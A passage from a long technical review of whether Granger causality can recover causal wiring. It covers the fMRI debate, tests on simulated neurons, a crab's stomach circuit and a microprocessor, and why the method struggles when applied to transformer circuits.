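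Roebroeck's group also objected that the blood-response part of a DCM can accommodate delays much more easily than the neural part, so the fitting procedure will attribute a delay in the data to the blood. Friston quoted this with approval, because it keeps differences in blood flow from being mistaken for neural influence. That helps when the delay comes from the blood, as it mostly did in the rats, but it would hide a delay that was really neural.

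Friston's main objection to Granger causality was about sampling rather than blood flow. In his example, region 2 has no direct connection to region 1 but can influence it through region 3. The influence acts continuously, but the recording consists of separate samples, so some of region 2's influence reaches region 1 through region 3 between one sample and the next. With the connection strengths Friston chose, the regression gives region 2 a coefficient of −0.044 for predicting region 1, although the direct connection is zero. The regression already includes region 3, so conditioning on it doesn't remove the error. The error grows as the samples get further apart.

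This problem doesn't arise in a system with only two regions, because there is no third region for influence to pass through. But testing only two regions of a real brain does little to help, because the test can't account for common drivers.

Roebroeck and Friston then closed the exchange with a paper they wrote with two colleagues, *Effective connectivity* (Valdes-Sosa et al., 2011). They distinguished temporal precedence from the effects of intervention, and saw a consensus that finding effective connectivity means comparing models that describe both the hidden neural activity and how it produces the recordings. They preferred to estimate these two parts together rather than deconvolve before running a Granger test, because errors in one part affect the other. This was closer to DCM's approach, but it didn't rule out Granger methods, some of which had begun to include models of the blood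 response.

### The NetSim simulations

A rat study with three regions couldn't show how often these methods fail. Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Network modelling methods for FMRI*, ran a much larger comparison using simulated scans, so that they knew every connection in advance. Their group, Oxford's FMRIB Analysis Group, released the data as *NetSim*, a set of 28 simulations that vary the network, the scanning protocol and the flaws in the data.

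Smith's group used the DCM equations to generate the scans. In the standard settings, as Sanchez-Romero and colleagues describe them, neural lags averaged about 50 milliseconds. This was realistic but on the long side, to give lag-based methods their best chance. The delay in the blood response varied between regions with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. A ten-minute session with one scan every three seconds gave 200 time points per region.

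The comparison covered methods ranging from simple correlation to models of the whole network, and treated finding a connection and finding its direction as separate problems. On good data, several methods were highly sensitive at finding connections, including partial correlation, which measures how closely two regions vary together after accounting for all the others. Direction was harder to find. Lag-based methods, which include Granger causality, did "very poorly".

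Patel's τ, the method that FMRIB singles out for finding direction, does not use time order. It compares two conditional probabilities: how often B is active when A is, and how often A is active when B is. If A drives B and B also has other inputs, B will often be active without A, but A will seldom be active without B. This asymmetry suggests that A drives B. FMRIB describes the method as reasonably successful. But Sanchez-Romero and colleagues later wrote that no method in the comparison was useful for finding direction, and Bielczyk and colleagues wrote that most had difficulty doing better than chance, even though the networks were sparse and the noise was mild.

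A rough calculation shows why time order helped so little. If the blood delays of two regions vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.7 seconds. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution, a region that becomes active 50 milliseconds before the region it drives has the earlier blood peak in only about 53 per cent of pairs. The order of the peaks is therefore little better than a coin toss for identifying the driver, even before accounting for slow sampling and noise.

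In 2012, FMRIB reported a mistake in the two simulations with the fastest scanning, one scan every 0.25 seconds. A filter meant to remove only very slow drifts had removed much more of the signal. This could have affected the results for Granger causality, which should benefit from fast scanning. The group reran both simulations and found no significant change in the main results, although Patel's τ and one other method became somewhat better at identifying the direction of connections.

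NetSim is strong evidence against inferring the direction of influence from time lags in ordinary fMRI. It provides less evidence about Granger causality on fast, clean recordings. It also can't be used to compare DCM fairly with the other methods because, as Bielczyk and colleagues point out, its data came from DCM's own equations.

### When a slow response does no harm

The defenders of Granger causality had a better argument than the worked example with regions A and B might suggest. Suppose A's blood signal S fades slowly after each burst of activity, following

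S(t) = 0.8S(t−1) + a(t).

The signal is slow, but we can recover the neural activity exactly by computing a(t) = S(t) − 0.8S(t−1). The past of S therefore contains the same information as the past of a. If we can do the same for B, a Granger test on the blood signals gives the same score as a test on the neural activity, even if B's signal fades at a different rate. A regression with enough lags makes this correction automatically.

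With a pure delay, as in the earlier example, a(t) has no effect on A's signal for five seconds, so subtraction cannot recover it any sooner. The defence therefore depends on the blood response starting immediately, even if it peaks much later.

It also depends on fast and accurate recording. If neural activity changes every 50 milliseconds and we scan every two seconds, we have one sample for every 40 values of a(t) and can't recover them individually. Noise also causes errors in the subtraction. Another region's signal may then supply some of the missing information, so that region appears to have an influence it doesn't have. Friston, Moran and Seth reviewed the theory and simulations available in 2013 and concluded that Granger causality may tolerate differences in the blood response, but not when they are combined with slow sampling and measurement noise. Their joint review is notable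 because Seth had worked on Granger methods and Friston on DCM.

Knowing each region's blood response does not solve the sampling problem. *Variational Bayesian causal connectivity analysis for fMRI* shows in simulations that a method given the true responses could still find an influence in the wrong direction after the data were downsampled.

The obvious remedy is to scan faster. Bielczyk and colleagues cite computational work by Seth, Chorley and Barnett suggesting that intervals below 100 milliseconds might be enough. In *Increasing fMRI Sampling Rate Improves Granger Causality Estimates* (2014), Lin, Ahveninen and colleagues scanned volunteers every 100 milliseconds, 20 times as often as usual, during a simple task in which the volunteers saw something and responded with a movement. The Granger scores improved significantly and showed the direction the researchers expected. But this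 test is easier than NetSim, because visual areas should lead motor areas by much more than 50 milliseconds in such a task.

### Comparing conditions

Wen, Rangarajan and Ding (2013), in *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?*, defended using the method to compare two conditions, such as paying attention and not paying attention, as neuroscientists often do. For these comparisons, they may not need the absolute score from A to B, as long as the score increases when the neural influence does.

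Wen and colleagues simulated two linked brain regions, using ten different strengths for the link. They calculated Granger scores from both the neural activity and the simulated scans, and checked whether the two sets of scores rose together. They repeated this 100 times for each setting, with 50 minutes of data per simulation, one scan every two seconds and moderate noise.

With a one-way link and identical blood responses, the fMRI score for the correct direction tracked the neural score in 95 per cent of experiments, and the fMRI score for the opposite direction tracked it in 1 per cent. With links in both directions, which are probably more typical of the brain, these figures were 50 and 0.5 per cent. The method missed many changes, but those it found were nearly always in the right direction.

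Wen and colleagues then let the blood delays differ between the regions by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds. Correct detections fell to 27.5 per cent and false ones rose to 8 per cent, so nearly a quarter of the detected changes were in the wrong direction. When they shifted the signals to cancel the difference in delay, correct detections rose to 37 per cent and false ones fell to 2 per cent. They knew how far to shift the signals because they had simulated them, but an experimenter would have to measure the delay in each region.

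These results support a narrower use of Granger causality than mapping the brain's connections. They also assume that only the strength of the link changes between conditions. In a real experiment, the blood response might change too. The score would also rise if region A's activity became more variable, even if the blood response and the connection stayed the same.

### Arteries and veins

If noise were the main problem, enough data should overcome it. Webb, Ferguson and colleagues (2013) tested this in *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy*, using scans of 1,240 people aged 7 to 40. They calculated Granger scores in both directions between 264 hubs of known brain networks and 7,266 small regions covering most of the grey matter, about 1.9 million pairs. In 26,602 pairs, or 1.4 per cent, one direction was significantly stronger than the other. When they split the sample into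 two halves of 620 people, the same direction was stronger in both halves for all but four of these pairs.

Such agreement would normally count in a method's favour, but the regions fell into much the same order whichever brain network the hub belonged to. The order ran from sources, which predicted other regions, to sinks, which other regions predicted. The sources were close to the arteries that bring blood into the brain, and the sinks were near the surface, next to the large veins that drain it.

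Webb and colleagues think the pattern arises because blood flows from arteries to veins. A change in blood oxygen, perhaps from a deeper breath, reaches some regions seconds before others, so the signal in the early regions predicts the signal in the late ones. This is the common-driver problem again, with the blood supply as the driver. Deconvolution would not remove this effect, because it corrects for how each region's blood responds to its own neurons, and these changes don't start with neurons. The team couldn't completely rule out regional differences in the blood response as a cause, but thought this less likely.

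Faster scanning didn't help either. The same pattern appeared in 80 people scanned every 0.72 seconds, at rest and during seven tasks. It also appeared in one man scanned 100 times, half of them while he watched Bugs Bunny cartoons.

The pattern hardly changes between tasks, which slightly supports Wen's argument. If blood flow adds the same bias to two conditions, comparing them should remove much of it. But breathing can differ between conditions, and then some of the bias would remain.

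### Where the field stands

Neither side won outright. Friston, Moran and Seth wrote in 2013 that naive use of Granger causality on fMRI data was unlikely to be informative, but they described careful studies that had produced testable hypotheses. In one, performance on a visual task was better when upper attention regions influenced lower ones more strongly, and worse when the opposite influence was stronger. They also noted that researchers accept the method more readily for electrical recordings, which are fast and do not lag behind neural activity.

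Researchers still routinely use Granger causality on fMRI, as Sanchez-Romero and colleagues observed in 2019. Only some of them deconvolve the signals first. Bielczyk and colleagues caution that deconvolution can be very noisy when the blood response is unknown.

Some researchers no longer rely on time order to infer the direction of a connection. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues compared several lag-based methods with methods that use the shape of the signals' distributions, which differs slightly from a bell curve. They used the NetSim simulator to model networks with feedback loops, with one scan every 1.2 seconds, and joined ten sessions to get 5,000 time points. Across all their simulations, several methods were correct about more than 80 per cent of the directed links they reported. Two new methods based on distribution shape also found more than 80 per cent of the true directed links.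 These results are much better than NetSim's, but they come from simulated data and require far more of it than a single ordinary session provides.

Bielczyk and colleagues concluded that each of the eight methods they reviewed had limitations in establishing connections across the whole brain. They give the example of the motor cortex, which is always active during movement. Its anatomy and timing suggest that it causes the movement, but in their view only an intervention can confirm this, such as a magnetic pulse through the skull or a study of brain damage.

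Researchers originally hoped that Granger causality would work across the whole brain without having to choose regions in advance. According to *Reconstructing brain causal dynamics for subject and task fingerprints* (2025), most studies using Granger causality or DCM still look at a small number of regions, and it remains unclear how well either method would work across the entire cortex with only a few scans per person.

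## Does it recover the wiring of systems that are already understood?

The fMRI dispute didn't settle how much of Granger causality's poor performance was due to the scanner. Even in NetSim, where every connection was known, the signals had passed through a simulated blood response. A fairer test needs fast, accurate recordings from a system whose wiring is already known. Researchers have tried this on simulated equations and neurons, a crab's stomach and a microprocessor.

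### Three coupled oscillators

Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *A study of problems encountered in Granger causality analysis from a neuroscience perspective*, started with a very favourable case, using data generated by linear equations of the kind the Granger test assumes. Their first system has three signals that tend to oscillate at 40, 10 and 50 cycles per second. Signal 1 drives signal 2, which drives signal 3. They calculated the score separately for each frequency, as neuroscientists often do when studying brain rhythms.

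Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, repeated the simulation 100 times and also got poor estimates from the standard method. The estimates were strongly biased with three lags, the number in the true equations, and varied widely between simulated recordings with 20 lags.

The problem comes from the reduced model, which leaves out X. Without X, Y's more distant past helps predict Y because it contains traces of X's past values. Even if the full model needs only a few lags, the exact reduced model generally needs infinitely many.

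We can see this in the earlier example, where X changes slowly and Y(t) = 0.5Y(t−1) + 0.4X(t−1) + noise. The full model needs one lag and has a residual variance of 1. The reduced model has a residual variance of 1.124 with one lag and 1.112 with unlimited lags. Using one lag therefore gives a score of 0.117 when it should be 0.106. Adding lags removes this bias, but the extra coefficients make the result noisier in a short recording.

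Fitting only the full model and calculating the reduced one from it avoids this problem. In the example, the equations for X and Y already determine how well Y's own past can predict Y, so a second regression is unnecessary. When Faes and colleagues did this, the estimates closely followed the true values for both real links and were negligible from signal 3 to signal 1, where there is no link. Barnett, Barrett and Seth got similar results from 10,000 simulated recordings of 500 time points each in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience* (2018).

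Barnett and colleagues added that researchers had known about the problem since 2006 and that their own widely used software already avoided it. Stokes and Purdon had earlier written in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al* (2017) that Stokes described a similar solution in a 2015 thesis, but that they thought it important to characterise the problem first. Better estimators solve the problem, leaving only the usual small upward bias, which shuffled or simulated data can correct.

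Stokes and Purdon also objected to what the score measures, a problem no estimator can fix. This objection is more about how strong a link is than whether it exists, so it comes up again below.

### Chains of simulated neurons

The wiring of neurons is harder to recover than that of linear equations because neurons fire in sudden spikes. *Causal Measures of Structure and Plasticity in Simulated and Living Neural Networks* (Cadotte, DeMarse and colleagues, 2008) simulated a chain of five neurons, each exciting the next with the same strength. Testing two neurons at a time produced the four real forward links and six false ones that skipped neurons, such as a link from neuron 1 to neuron 3. The backward scores were all 0.02 or less. Conditional Granger causality removed the false links and left the correct chain.

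They then placed a five-neuron chain inside a network of 100 neurons and analysed only the five. Any of the other 95 neurons could have acted as a hidden common driver, but the conditional test still recovered the chain.

This is a real success, but the conditions made it easier. Connections in the chain had a strength of 40 millivolts, compared with 1 to 4 millivolts for most other excitatory connections in the network, so the hidden neurons had relatively little influence on any one neuron in the chain. Each neuron also received its own random input, which created independent variation that the test could trace from one neuron to the next.

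### The crab's stomach

A real circuit whose wiring is known can also serve as a test. The crab *Cancer borealis* has a cluster of 26 neurons that controls parts of its stomach. About a third of them belong to the pyloric circuit, which rhythmically moves a filter so that small food particles pass through and large ones stay behind for more chewing. Three types of neuron, called PD, LP and PY, fire in that order about once a second.

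Researchers had established the wiring by recording inside the neurons and removing cells from the circuit, mostly in lobsters, which have the same core circuit. PD and LP inhibit each other, as do LP and PY. PD also inhibits PY, but PY has no connection to PD.

Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, recorded the circuit in four crabs. The significant links formed a ring from PD to LP to PY and back to PD. The link from PY to PD appeared in all four animals, although no such connection exists. The ring also lacks three of the five real connections.

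The PD neurons are part of a pacemaker that produces bursts of activity by itself. PY always fires before the next PD burst, so its activity helps predict the burst without causing it. The models used only the last 400 milliseconds of each signal, less than half a cycle. PD is silent for much of the cycle, and a short stretch of silence probably gives little information about when the next burst will start, so PY's activity improves the prediction.

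Kispersky and colleagues kept the history short because a rhythmic signal becomes very easy to predict from its own past once the models include a whole cycle. No other neuron can then improve the prediction, so the test would miss real influences. They also thought PY's real but indirect influence on PD through LP was too slow to show up within 400 milliseconds, so with the short history it was unlikely to explain the false link.

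To check that the rhythm was responsible, they simulated three neurons with the same wiring but irregular firing. The test detected four of the five connections and narrowly missed the fifth (p = 0.06). It detected no link from the PY neuron to the PD neuron (p = 0.33). The simulations also showed that the method can detect inhibition, which Cadotte and colleagues had doubted.

Kispersky and colleagues also analysed 84 simulations that modelled the circuit more realistically. The score for the nonexistent link averaged 0.22 in the 29 simulations with a normal rhythm and 0.15 in the 55 with an abnormal one. This difference supports the same explanation, but less strongly than 84 independent simulations would, because the simulations came from just 12 networks, each run at seven temperatures.

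In *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, Srinivasan and Stevens (2011) predicted that Granger causality would report even more false connections in vertebrate brains than in the crab's stomach circuit. A crab's stomach has to keep working when part of the circuit changes, so circuits with different properties can produce the same rhythm. Vertebrate brains also have redundant neurons, so their activity doesn't depend on any single connection. The crab study tested the effect of rhythm rather than redundancy, so this remains a prediction. It is relevant to transformers because their later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head.

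### Networks whose neurons move together

False links can also appear without a regular rhythm. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, studied networks whose neurons influence one another strongly, which makes their activity highly correlated. They showed that even sophisticated inference methods, with unlimited data from every neuron, are biased towards reporting connections between neurons that are highly correlated but unconnected. These errors arose because the statistical model did not match how the network behaved.

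We can produce an error of this kind by changing the earlier common-driver example. Suppose Z reaches X after one step and Y after two, but both respond to the square of Z:

X(t) = Z(t−1)² + noise,
Y(t) = Z(t−2)² + noise.

Z is normally distributed around zero, and we scale it so that its square has a variance of 1, like the noise. A linear model can't use Z to predict Y, because positive and negative values of the same size have the same effect. X already contains the square of Z, so it does help predict Y. The false score from X to Y is 0.29, the same as when nobody had recorded Z, even though we have now recorded Z perfectly and conditioned on it.

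Conditional transfer entropy would avoid this error if there were enough data. Das and Fiete suggested recording the network while a simple suppressive input pushes it far from its usual activity. This might reduce the bias, but the input is itself an intervention.

The ordinary test also has trouble with activity that changes slowly. Friston, Bastos and colleagues calculated what scores to expect from realistic models of interacting groups of neurons in *Granger causality revisited* (2014). The test recovered the true direction of influence when measurement noise was low. It became unreliable when slow, barely stable patterns dominated the activity, as they can in a strongly recurrent network.

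### A microprocessor

Neuroscientists normally cannot check their conclusions against a complete wiring diagram. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did so by applying standard methods from brain research to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers such as the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed the chip through a microscope, identified 3,510 transistors and built a simulator that reproduces the state of every one. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

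Jonas and Kording ran conditional Granger causality on five areas of the chip. Two belonged to the decoder, which turns each instruction into signals that control the rest of the chip. The other three contained status bits, registers and the accumulator, which all store information. For each area, they added up the switching of nearby transistors and smoothed the result to imitate an electrode that records many neurons at once.

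The analysis correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator. It also found an influence from the decoder to the registers, which fits the decoder's job of controlling them. But for Donkey Kong it reported communication between the two parts of the decoder, which work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

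Jonas and Kording concluded that the method gave limited insight into how the processor works. They did not report an error rate, and a handful of arrows among five areas are too few to estimate one well. The test also used blurred signals. The exact state of each transistor, which the simulator could supply, might have given a better result.

But exact signals would have caused other problems, because the chip is deterministic. *Advances in causal discovery methods for ecological time series* explains that in a deterministic system one variable can contain complete information about all the others, so removing X from the models may make no difference.

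The test can also miss some ways that logic circuits combine their inputs. When an adder adds two bits, the last digit of the sum is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent fair coin tosses, knowing one doesn't help predict the digit, but knowing both is enough to predict it exactly. Testing either input alone therefore gives a transfer entropy of zero. Conditioning on the other input raises it to 0.69 nats, the full uncertainty of a coin toss. Linear Granger causality is zero in both cases, because no weighted sum of the two inputs predicts the digit.

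### Breaking the chip one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording also intervened by forcing each transistor permanently on and checking whether each game could still draw its first picture. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped just one, although these four counts add up to 3,511.

Each transistor on the chip does a small part of a general operation, such as adding two numbers, that a particular game may or may not need when it starts. So a neuroscientist who called one of those 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong. The result might not carry over to a fourth game.

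The interventions also failed to explain the chip, but their results were correct, whereas some of the Granger arrows misrepresented how the chip's parts influence one another. Forcing that transistor on did stop that game. The lesion results showed that a component was relevant to a behaviour, but not what it computed.

Jonas and Kording thought that lesions would be much more informative if they could control exactly which instructions the processor ran. If it performed only addition, the transistors whose failure caused errors would be good candidates for the adder. They also noted that a researcher who already knew about adders could have looked for one. Both suggestions require a hypothesis about the computation, which a list of damaged transistors or a map of predictive links doesn't provide.

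Observing single transistors was no more helpful. Some switched much more often when the latest pixel had a particular brightness, so a neuroscientist might describe them as tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording examined five such transistors and knew from the design that none was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness.

### Does a larger score mean a stronger influence?

Someone looking for a circuit usually wants to rank connections as well as detect them, so that the strongest can go into the circuit diagram. Stokes and Purdon's second objection applies to this ranking. They simulated one signal driving another and changed only the receiver's own rhythm, from 10 to 30 to 50 cycles per second. The receiver behaved very differently in the three cases, but the Granger scores at every frequency were the same in all three.

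The same thing happens in the true-link example if we change how long Y remembers its own past. Let

Y(t) = cY(t−1) + 0.4X(t−1) + noise,

with X and the noise as in the original example. We can then compare the score with what happens after somebody raises X by one unit for a single step.

| Y's memory, c | Granger score | Total response of Y, summed over time | Variance in Y due to X | Share of Y's variance due to X |
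|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.84 | 14% |

The total response increases tenfold while the score stays the same. A longer memory prolongs the effects of X and the noise equally, so X's share of the variance doesn't change.

Stokes and Purdon considered this a serious defect, because neuroscientists want to explain the activity they observe in the receiver. Faes and colleagues confirmed the result but thought it "absolutely reasonable" for a measure of relative influence. They recommended combining the measure with the receiver's total power at each frequency, which recovers the amount of power that came from the sender. In the table, this means multiplying the 14 per cent share by Y's total variance.

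Barnett and colleagues replied, much as Barrett and Barnett had in 2013, that Granger causality measures information flow rather than mechanism, so it doesn't have to reflect the receiver's dynamics. But it still can't rank links by how much the receiver would change if the sender changed. The dispute matters less for detecting links, because in this example the score is zero only if the coefficient of X is zero, whatever the value of c.

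In the crab simulations, Kispersky and colleagues compared the Granger score of each connection with the strength of its synapse, the junction through which one neuron acts on another. For each of the five connections, synaptic strength explained at most 5 per cent of the variation in the score. They argued that the score depends on both the strength of the synapse and the properties of the receiving neuron, such as how easily it fires.

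The two studies differ on whether the score depends on the receiver because they changed different things. In the linear example, we changed Y's memory and kept the coefficient fixed at 0.4. Making a real neuron more excitable increases its response to the same synaptic input, which is more like raising the coefficient. The score therefore depends on the receiver's sensitivity but, in the linear system, not on its memory.

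In simpler neurons, the score can follow synaptic strength over a limited range. Cadotte and colleagues varied the strength of one connection between two simulated neurons from 0 to 75 millivolts. The score rose roughly linearly between 15 and 45 millivolts and hardly changed outside that range. They used this curve to estimate connection strengths in their chains. In the 100-neuron network, the estimates became too low further down the chain, probably because they had left neurons out of the analysis.

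### Influence in both directions

Chicharro and Ledberg (2012), in *When Two Become One*, argue that a causal connection may have no single correct strength to recover. They separate the questions of whether a causal connection exists, how it works, and how large its effect is. Their paper concerns the third, for a system running undisturbed.

They say that X has a "natural causal effect" on Y if observing a value of X tells us the same about Y as setting X to that value would:

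P(y | x) = P(y | do(x)).

This equation holds if Y has no influence on X and the two have no common driver. If Y does influence X, part of what X sends to Y may have come from Y a moment earlier, so we can't credit that part to X alone. Chicharro and Ledberg conclude that it makes no sense to divide the joint activity into an effect of X on Y and an effect of Y on X. In their example, the visual area MT influences how another visual area, V1, responds to an image, but MT's own activity depends on what V1 has already processed.

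Conditioning on Y's past, as the Granger test does, only partly solves this, because it makes the equation hold only at a single moment. To reproduce the system's normal activity, someone setting X would have to choose each value based on what Y had just done, so the resulting effect would come from both X and Y. Chicharro and Ledberg therefore recommend using transfer entropy only to test whether a connection exists, and only if no common driver is missing from the analysis.

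Their conclusion applies to questions about undisturbed activity. The effect of deliberately changing X is still well defined when influence runs both ways, and they acknowledge that researchers sometimes want to know that effect. Interpretability researchers usually do when they ablate an attention head. Within one pass through a transformer, later layers also can't influence earlier ones, so common drivers are the greater concern there.

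Comparing Granger scores in the two directions can be especially misleading. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) report from earlier work that when the receiver in a communication system also sends signals back to the sender, the score can be larger in the direction opposite to the message, even with ideal measurements.

A small system shows how. Suppose A knows a slowly changing quantity M, such as the temperature outside, and B has to keep track of it. At each step, B sends its current estimate to A. A replies with the error in that estimate, and B corrects half of the error it receives. The reply reaches B with some noise:

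A(t) = M(t) − B(t−1),
B(t) = B(t−1) + 0.5[A(t−1) + noise].

The noise has a variance of 1, and M changes at each step by a random amount with a variance of 0.01. All of B's information about M comes from A.

If we predict A from its own past alone, we have to guess how the latest noise changed B's estimate, and the residual variance is 0.26. If we also know B's past, we can work out the previous value of M exactly, so only M's small random change remains unknown. The residual variance falls to 0.01, so the score from B to A is ln(0.26/0.01), or about 3.26.

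In the other direction, B's past already predicts M fairly well, and therefore also the correction that A will send. Adding A's past reduces the residual variance from 0.276 to 0.25, which gives a score of only about 0.10. The score is more than 30 times as large against the flow of the message as along it.

Both links are real, since changing either signal would affect the other. But it would be wrong to conclude from the larger score that B was passing A information about the temperature. B's reports are hard to predict mainly because they contain noise, and the Granger score does not distinguish that noise from information about M.

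Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the problem to Granger causality not specifying what the information is about. They propose defining information flow by a particular message, such as which picture an experimenter showed to an animal. Their measure uses recordings rather than interventions, and under ideal measurement it guarantees an unbroken path for that message from the system's input to its output. But the researcher must choose the message in advance and observe what the parts of the system send to one another.

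## What counts as time inside a transformer?

Granger's definition depends on knowing which values came earlier. This was clear in every system in the previous section, because neurons fire and transistors switch at definite moments. A transformer has two orderings that could serve as time. One is depth, because layer 1 runs before layer 2. The other is token position, because the computation at the second "Mrs" can use everything up to that point in the text. The choice of ordering determines what counts as a component's own past, and therefore which links a test could detect.

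### Depth as the clock

Researchers often treat depth as time. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) compares the layer-by-layer updates of the residual stream to the small steps that simple numerical methods use to trace a moving object's path. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) tracked single coordinates of the residual stream through the layers and found strong continuity, as one might expect when each layer adds to the old vector instead of replacing it.

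However, circuits usually consist of attention heads and feed-forward layers rather than residual stream coordinates. A head belongs to one layer and computes once per token, so within a single token it has no earlier values for the reduced model to use.

*C07 — Granger Causality*, part of the documentation for a set of circuit-testing tools, proposes a way round this. It uses the head with the same number in the preceding layer as the missing past. If we write 8.3 for head 3 of layer 8, then head 5.1 Granger-causes head 8.3 when

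Var(8.3 | 7.3) > Var(8.3 | 7.3, 5.1),

with the variances estimated over many prompts. But head 7.3 is not an earlier state of head 8.3. The two have separate weights and may do unrelated things. The numbering is also arbitrary. Because heads in a layer work in parallel, we could swap the numbers of heads 7.3 and 7.4 without changing anything the network computes. The swap could still change the score, because the test would now condition on a different head. The documentation itself warns of another problem, that common inputs from the residual stream can confound the result.

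Residual stream coordinates have values at earlier layers, but the choice of coordinates is also arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not affect the model's behaviour. It would generally change the scores between coordinates, however. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) also cites earlier work in which a linear map aligned the representations in adjacent layers almost perfectly, so there may be little left for a test to explain.

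Looped models are an exception because they run the same block of layers repeatedly. Each head computes once per loop, so it has a real past along depth. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four of these models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. Three quickly settled into a cycle in which each layer's state was almost the same on every loop and the heads' attention patterns stopped changing. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. Once a model has settled, a head's past predicts its present state almost perfectly, so only the first few loops are useful for a Granger test.

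Brain researchers wanted time order mainly to find the direction of influence. In an ordinary transformer, the architecture already fixes that direction, because a head can affect only later layers and heads in the same layer can't affect each other. We still need to find out which of the permitted links the network uses, and we learn no more about that from the depth clock than from an ordinary regression across prompts.

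### Token position as the clock

A head has a history across token positions. It applies the same weights at every token, so we can record its output at each token in turn, much as we would record a neuron over time.

When time is measured in token positions, most of the path from one layer to the next takes no time. Suppose head A in layer 3 writes to the residual stream at the second "Mrs", and head B in layer 5 reads it at the same position. The influence then has a lag of zero, but a Granger test uses only A's values at earlier tokens. If A's output were independent from one token to the next, the test would miss the link, however strong it was. We could add A's current value to the regression, which is legitimate because the architecture rules out influence from B to A. But then the evidence for the link would no longer come from predictive precedence.

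*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that only attention carries information between positions. In the induction circuit, the later head, at the second "Mrs", reads information that the early head wrote at "Tindall", so the circuit contains a lagged link.

This lag depends on the text, because the later head attends to a matching mark rather than to a fixed distance. It is a few tokens in our example but could be 50 in a longer passage. A standard Granger regression uses one coefficient per lag for the whole recording. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) describes a transformer as a nonlinear autoregression whose coefficients vary over time. A regression with fixed coefficients averages the positions where the head used a particular lag with the many where it attended elsewhere.

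Regularities in language can also make one feature predict another. A passage about cooking tends to stay about cooking, so a feature that responds to food at one token predicts other food-related features at later tokens, whether or not attention carries information between those tokens.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured this persistence in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. After a sparse autoencoder feature became active, later activations stayed aligned with its direction for some time. The alignment faded faster in text made by joining sentences from different documents, even though attention could still reach across the joins. This suggests that much of the persistence comes from the continuity of the document.

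In a second experiment, past feature activations from the same document helped to reconstruct later activations, but replacing them with activations from unrelated text removed the benefit. The true context therefore matters, but we can't tell why from this control, because the replacement both changes the subject and breaks any link through attention.

Activation statistics also change along the text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the correlation between activations a fixed distance apart depends on their position in the sequence, which violates the assumption of stationarity. It also found that a combination of the activations at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance of a token's activation. Some of this is automatic, because 500 random vectors in a 2,000-dimensional space span a quarter of its dimensions and so would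 account for about a quarter of the variance of another random vector.

The token clock does provide one useful check. When the model reads a text it did not write, layer 10 cannot affect layer 2 at any position. Any Granger score from layer 10 to layer 2 is therefore false, and its size gives some idea of how large a score the text alone can produce. The check fails when the model writes its own text, because layer 10 helps choose the next token, which layer 2 then processes.

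### Why complete conditioning gives zero

Both clocks run into a more basic problem. To see it, let r(l, t) be the residual stream after layer l at token t. In this notation, the update described earlier is

r(l, t) = r(l−1, t) + sum of the heads' outputs + feed-forward output.

Let B be a head in layer l. It computes

B(t) = Σ w(t, s) · W · r(l−1, s),

where the sum runs over all positions s up to t. W is a fixed matrix, and B calculates the attention weights w(t, s) from the same stream vectors. If we call all these stream vectors R, then B(t) = g(R), where the model's weights completely determine the function g.

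Now take a head A in an earlier layer whose output B really uses. A's output is one of the terms that add up to R, so changing A changes R, which changes B. But once we know R, we know B exactly, and learning A's output as well can't reduce our uncertainty any further:

T(A→B | R) = H(B | R) − H(B | R, A) = 0 − 0 = 0.

The same holds for every earlier component, so every score is zero. In one sense this is correct, because A can affect B only through the stream and so adds no information beyond what the stream contains. But all heads communicate through the stream, so a test that treats a zero score as the absence of a link will never find one.

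Leaving R out and conditioning on the individual components doesn't solve the problem. A is a function of the streams it reads, which are sums of the token embeddings and the outputs of components before A. If we condition on all of those, we already know A, so adding it to the predictive model makes no difference.

The token clock leads to the same result. The next token is usually unpredictable, so B's past doesn't determine B's present. But A's past is a function of the earlier tokens, so once we condition on those tokens, it can't improve the prediction of B. On either clock, a positive score can appear only if the analyst has conditioned on too little or used a statistical model that doesn't fit. The second possibility matters in practice because a linear regression can't reproduce the way attention weights depend on the stream. It leaves an error even when it includes all of R, and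 A's past may predict part of that error, producing a positive score.

With less conditioning, the prompt becomes a common driver of every component, like the unrecorded Z in the earlier example. Conditioning on Z removed the false link in that example but would have left a true link from X intact, because X also had random variation of its own. An ordinary transformer component has no random variation of its own, so conditioning fully on the prompt removes true links as well as false ones.

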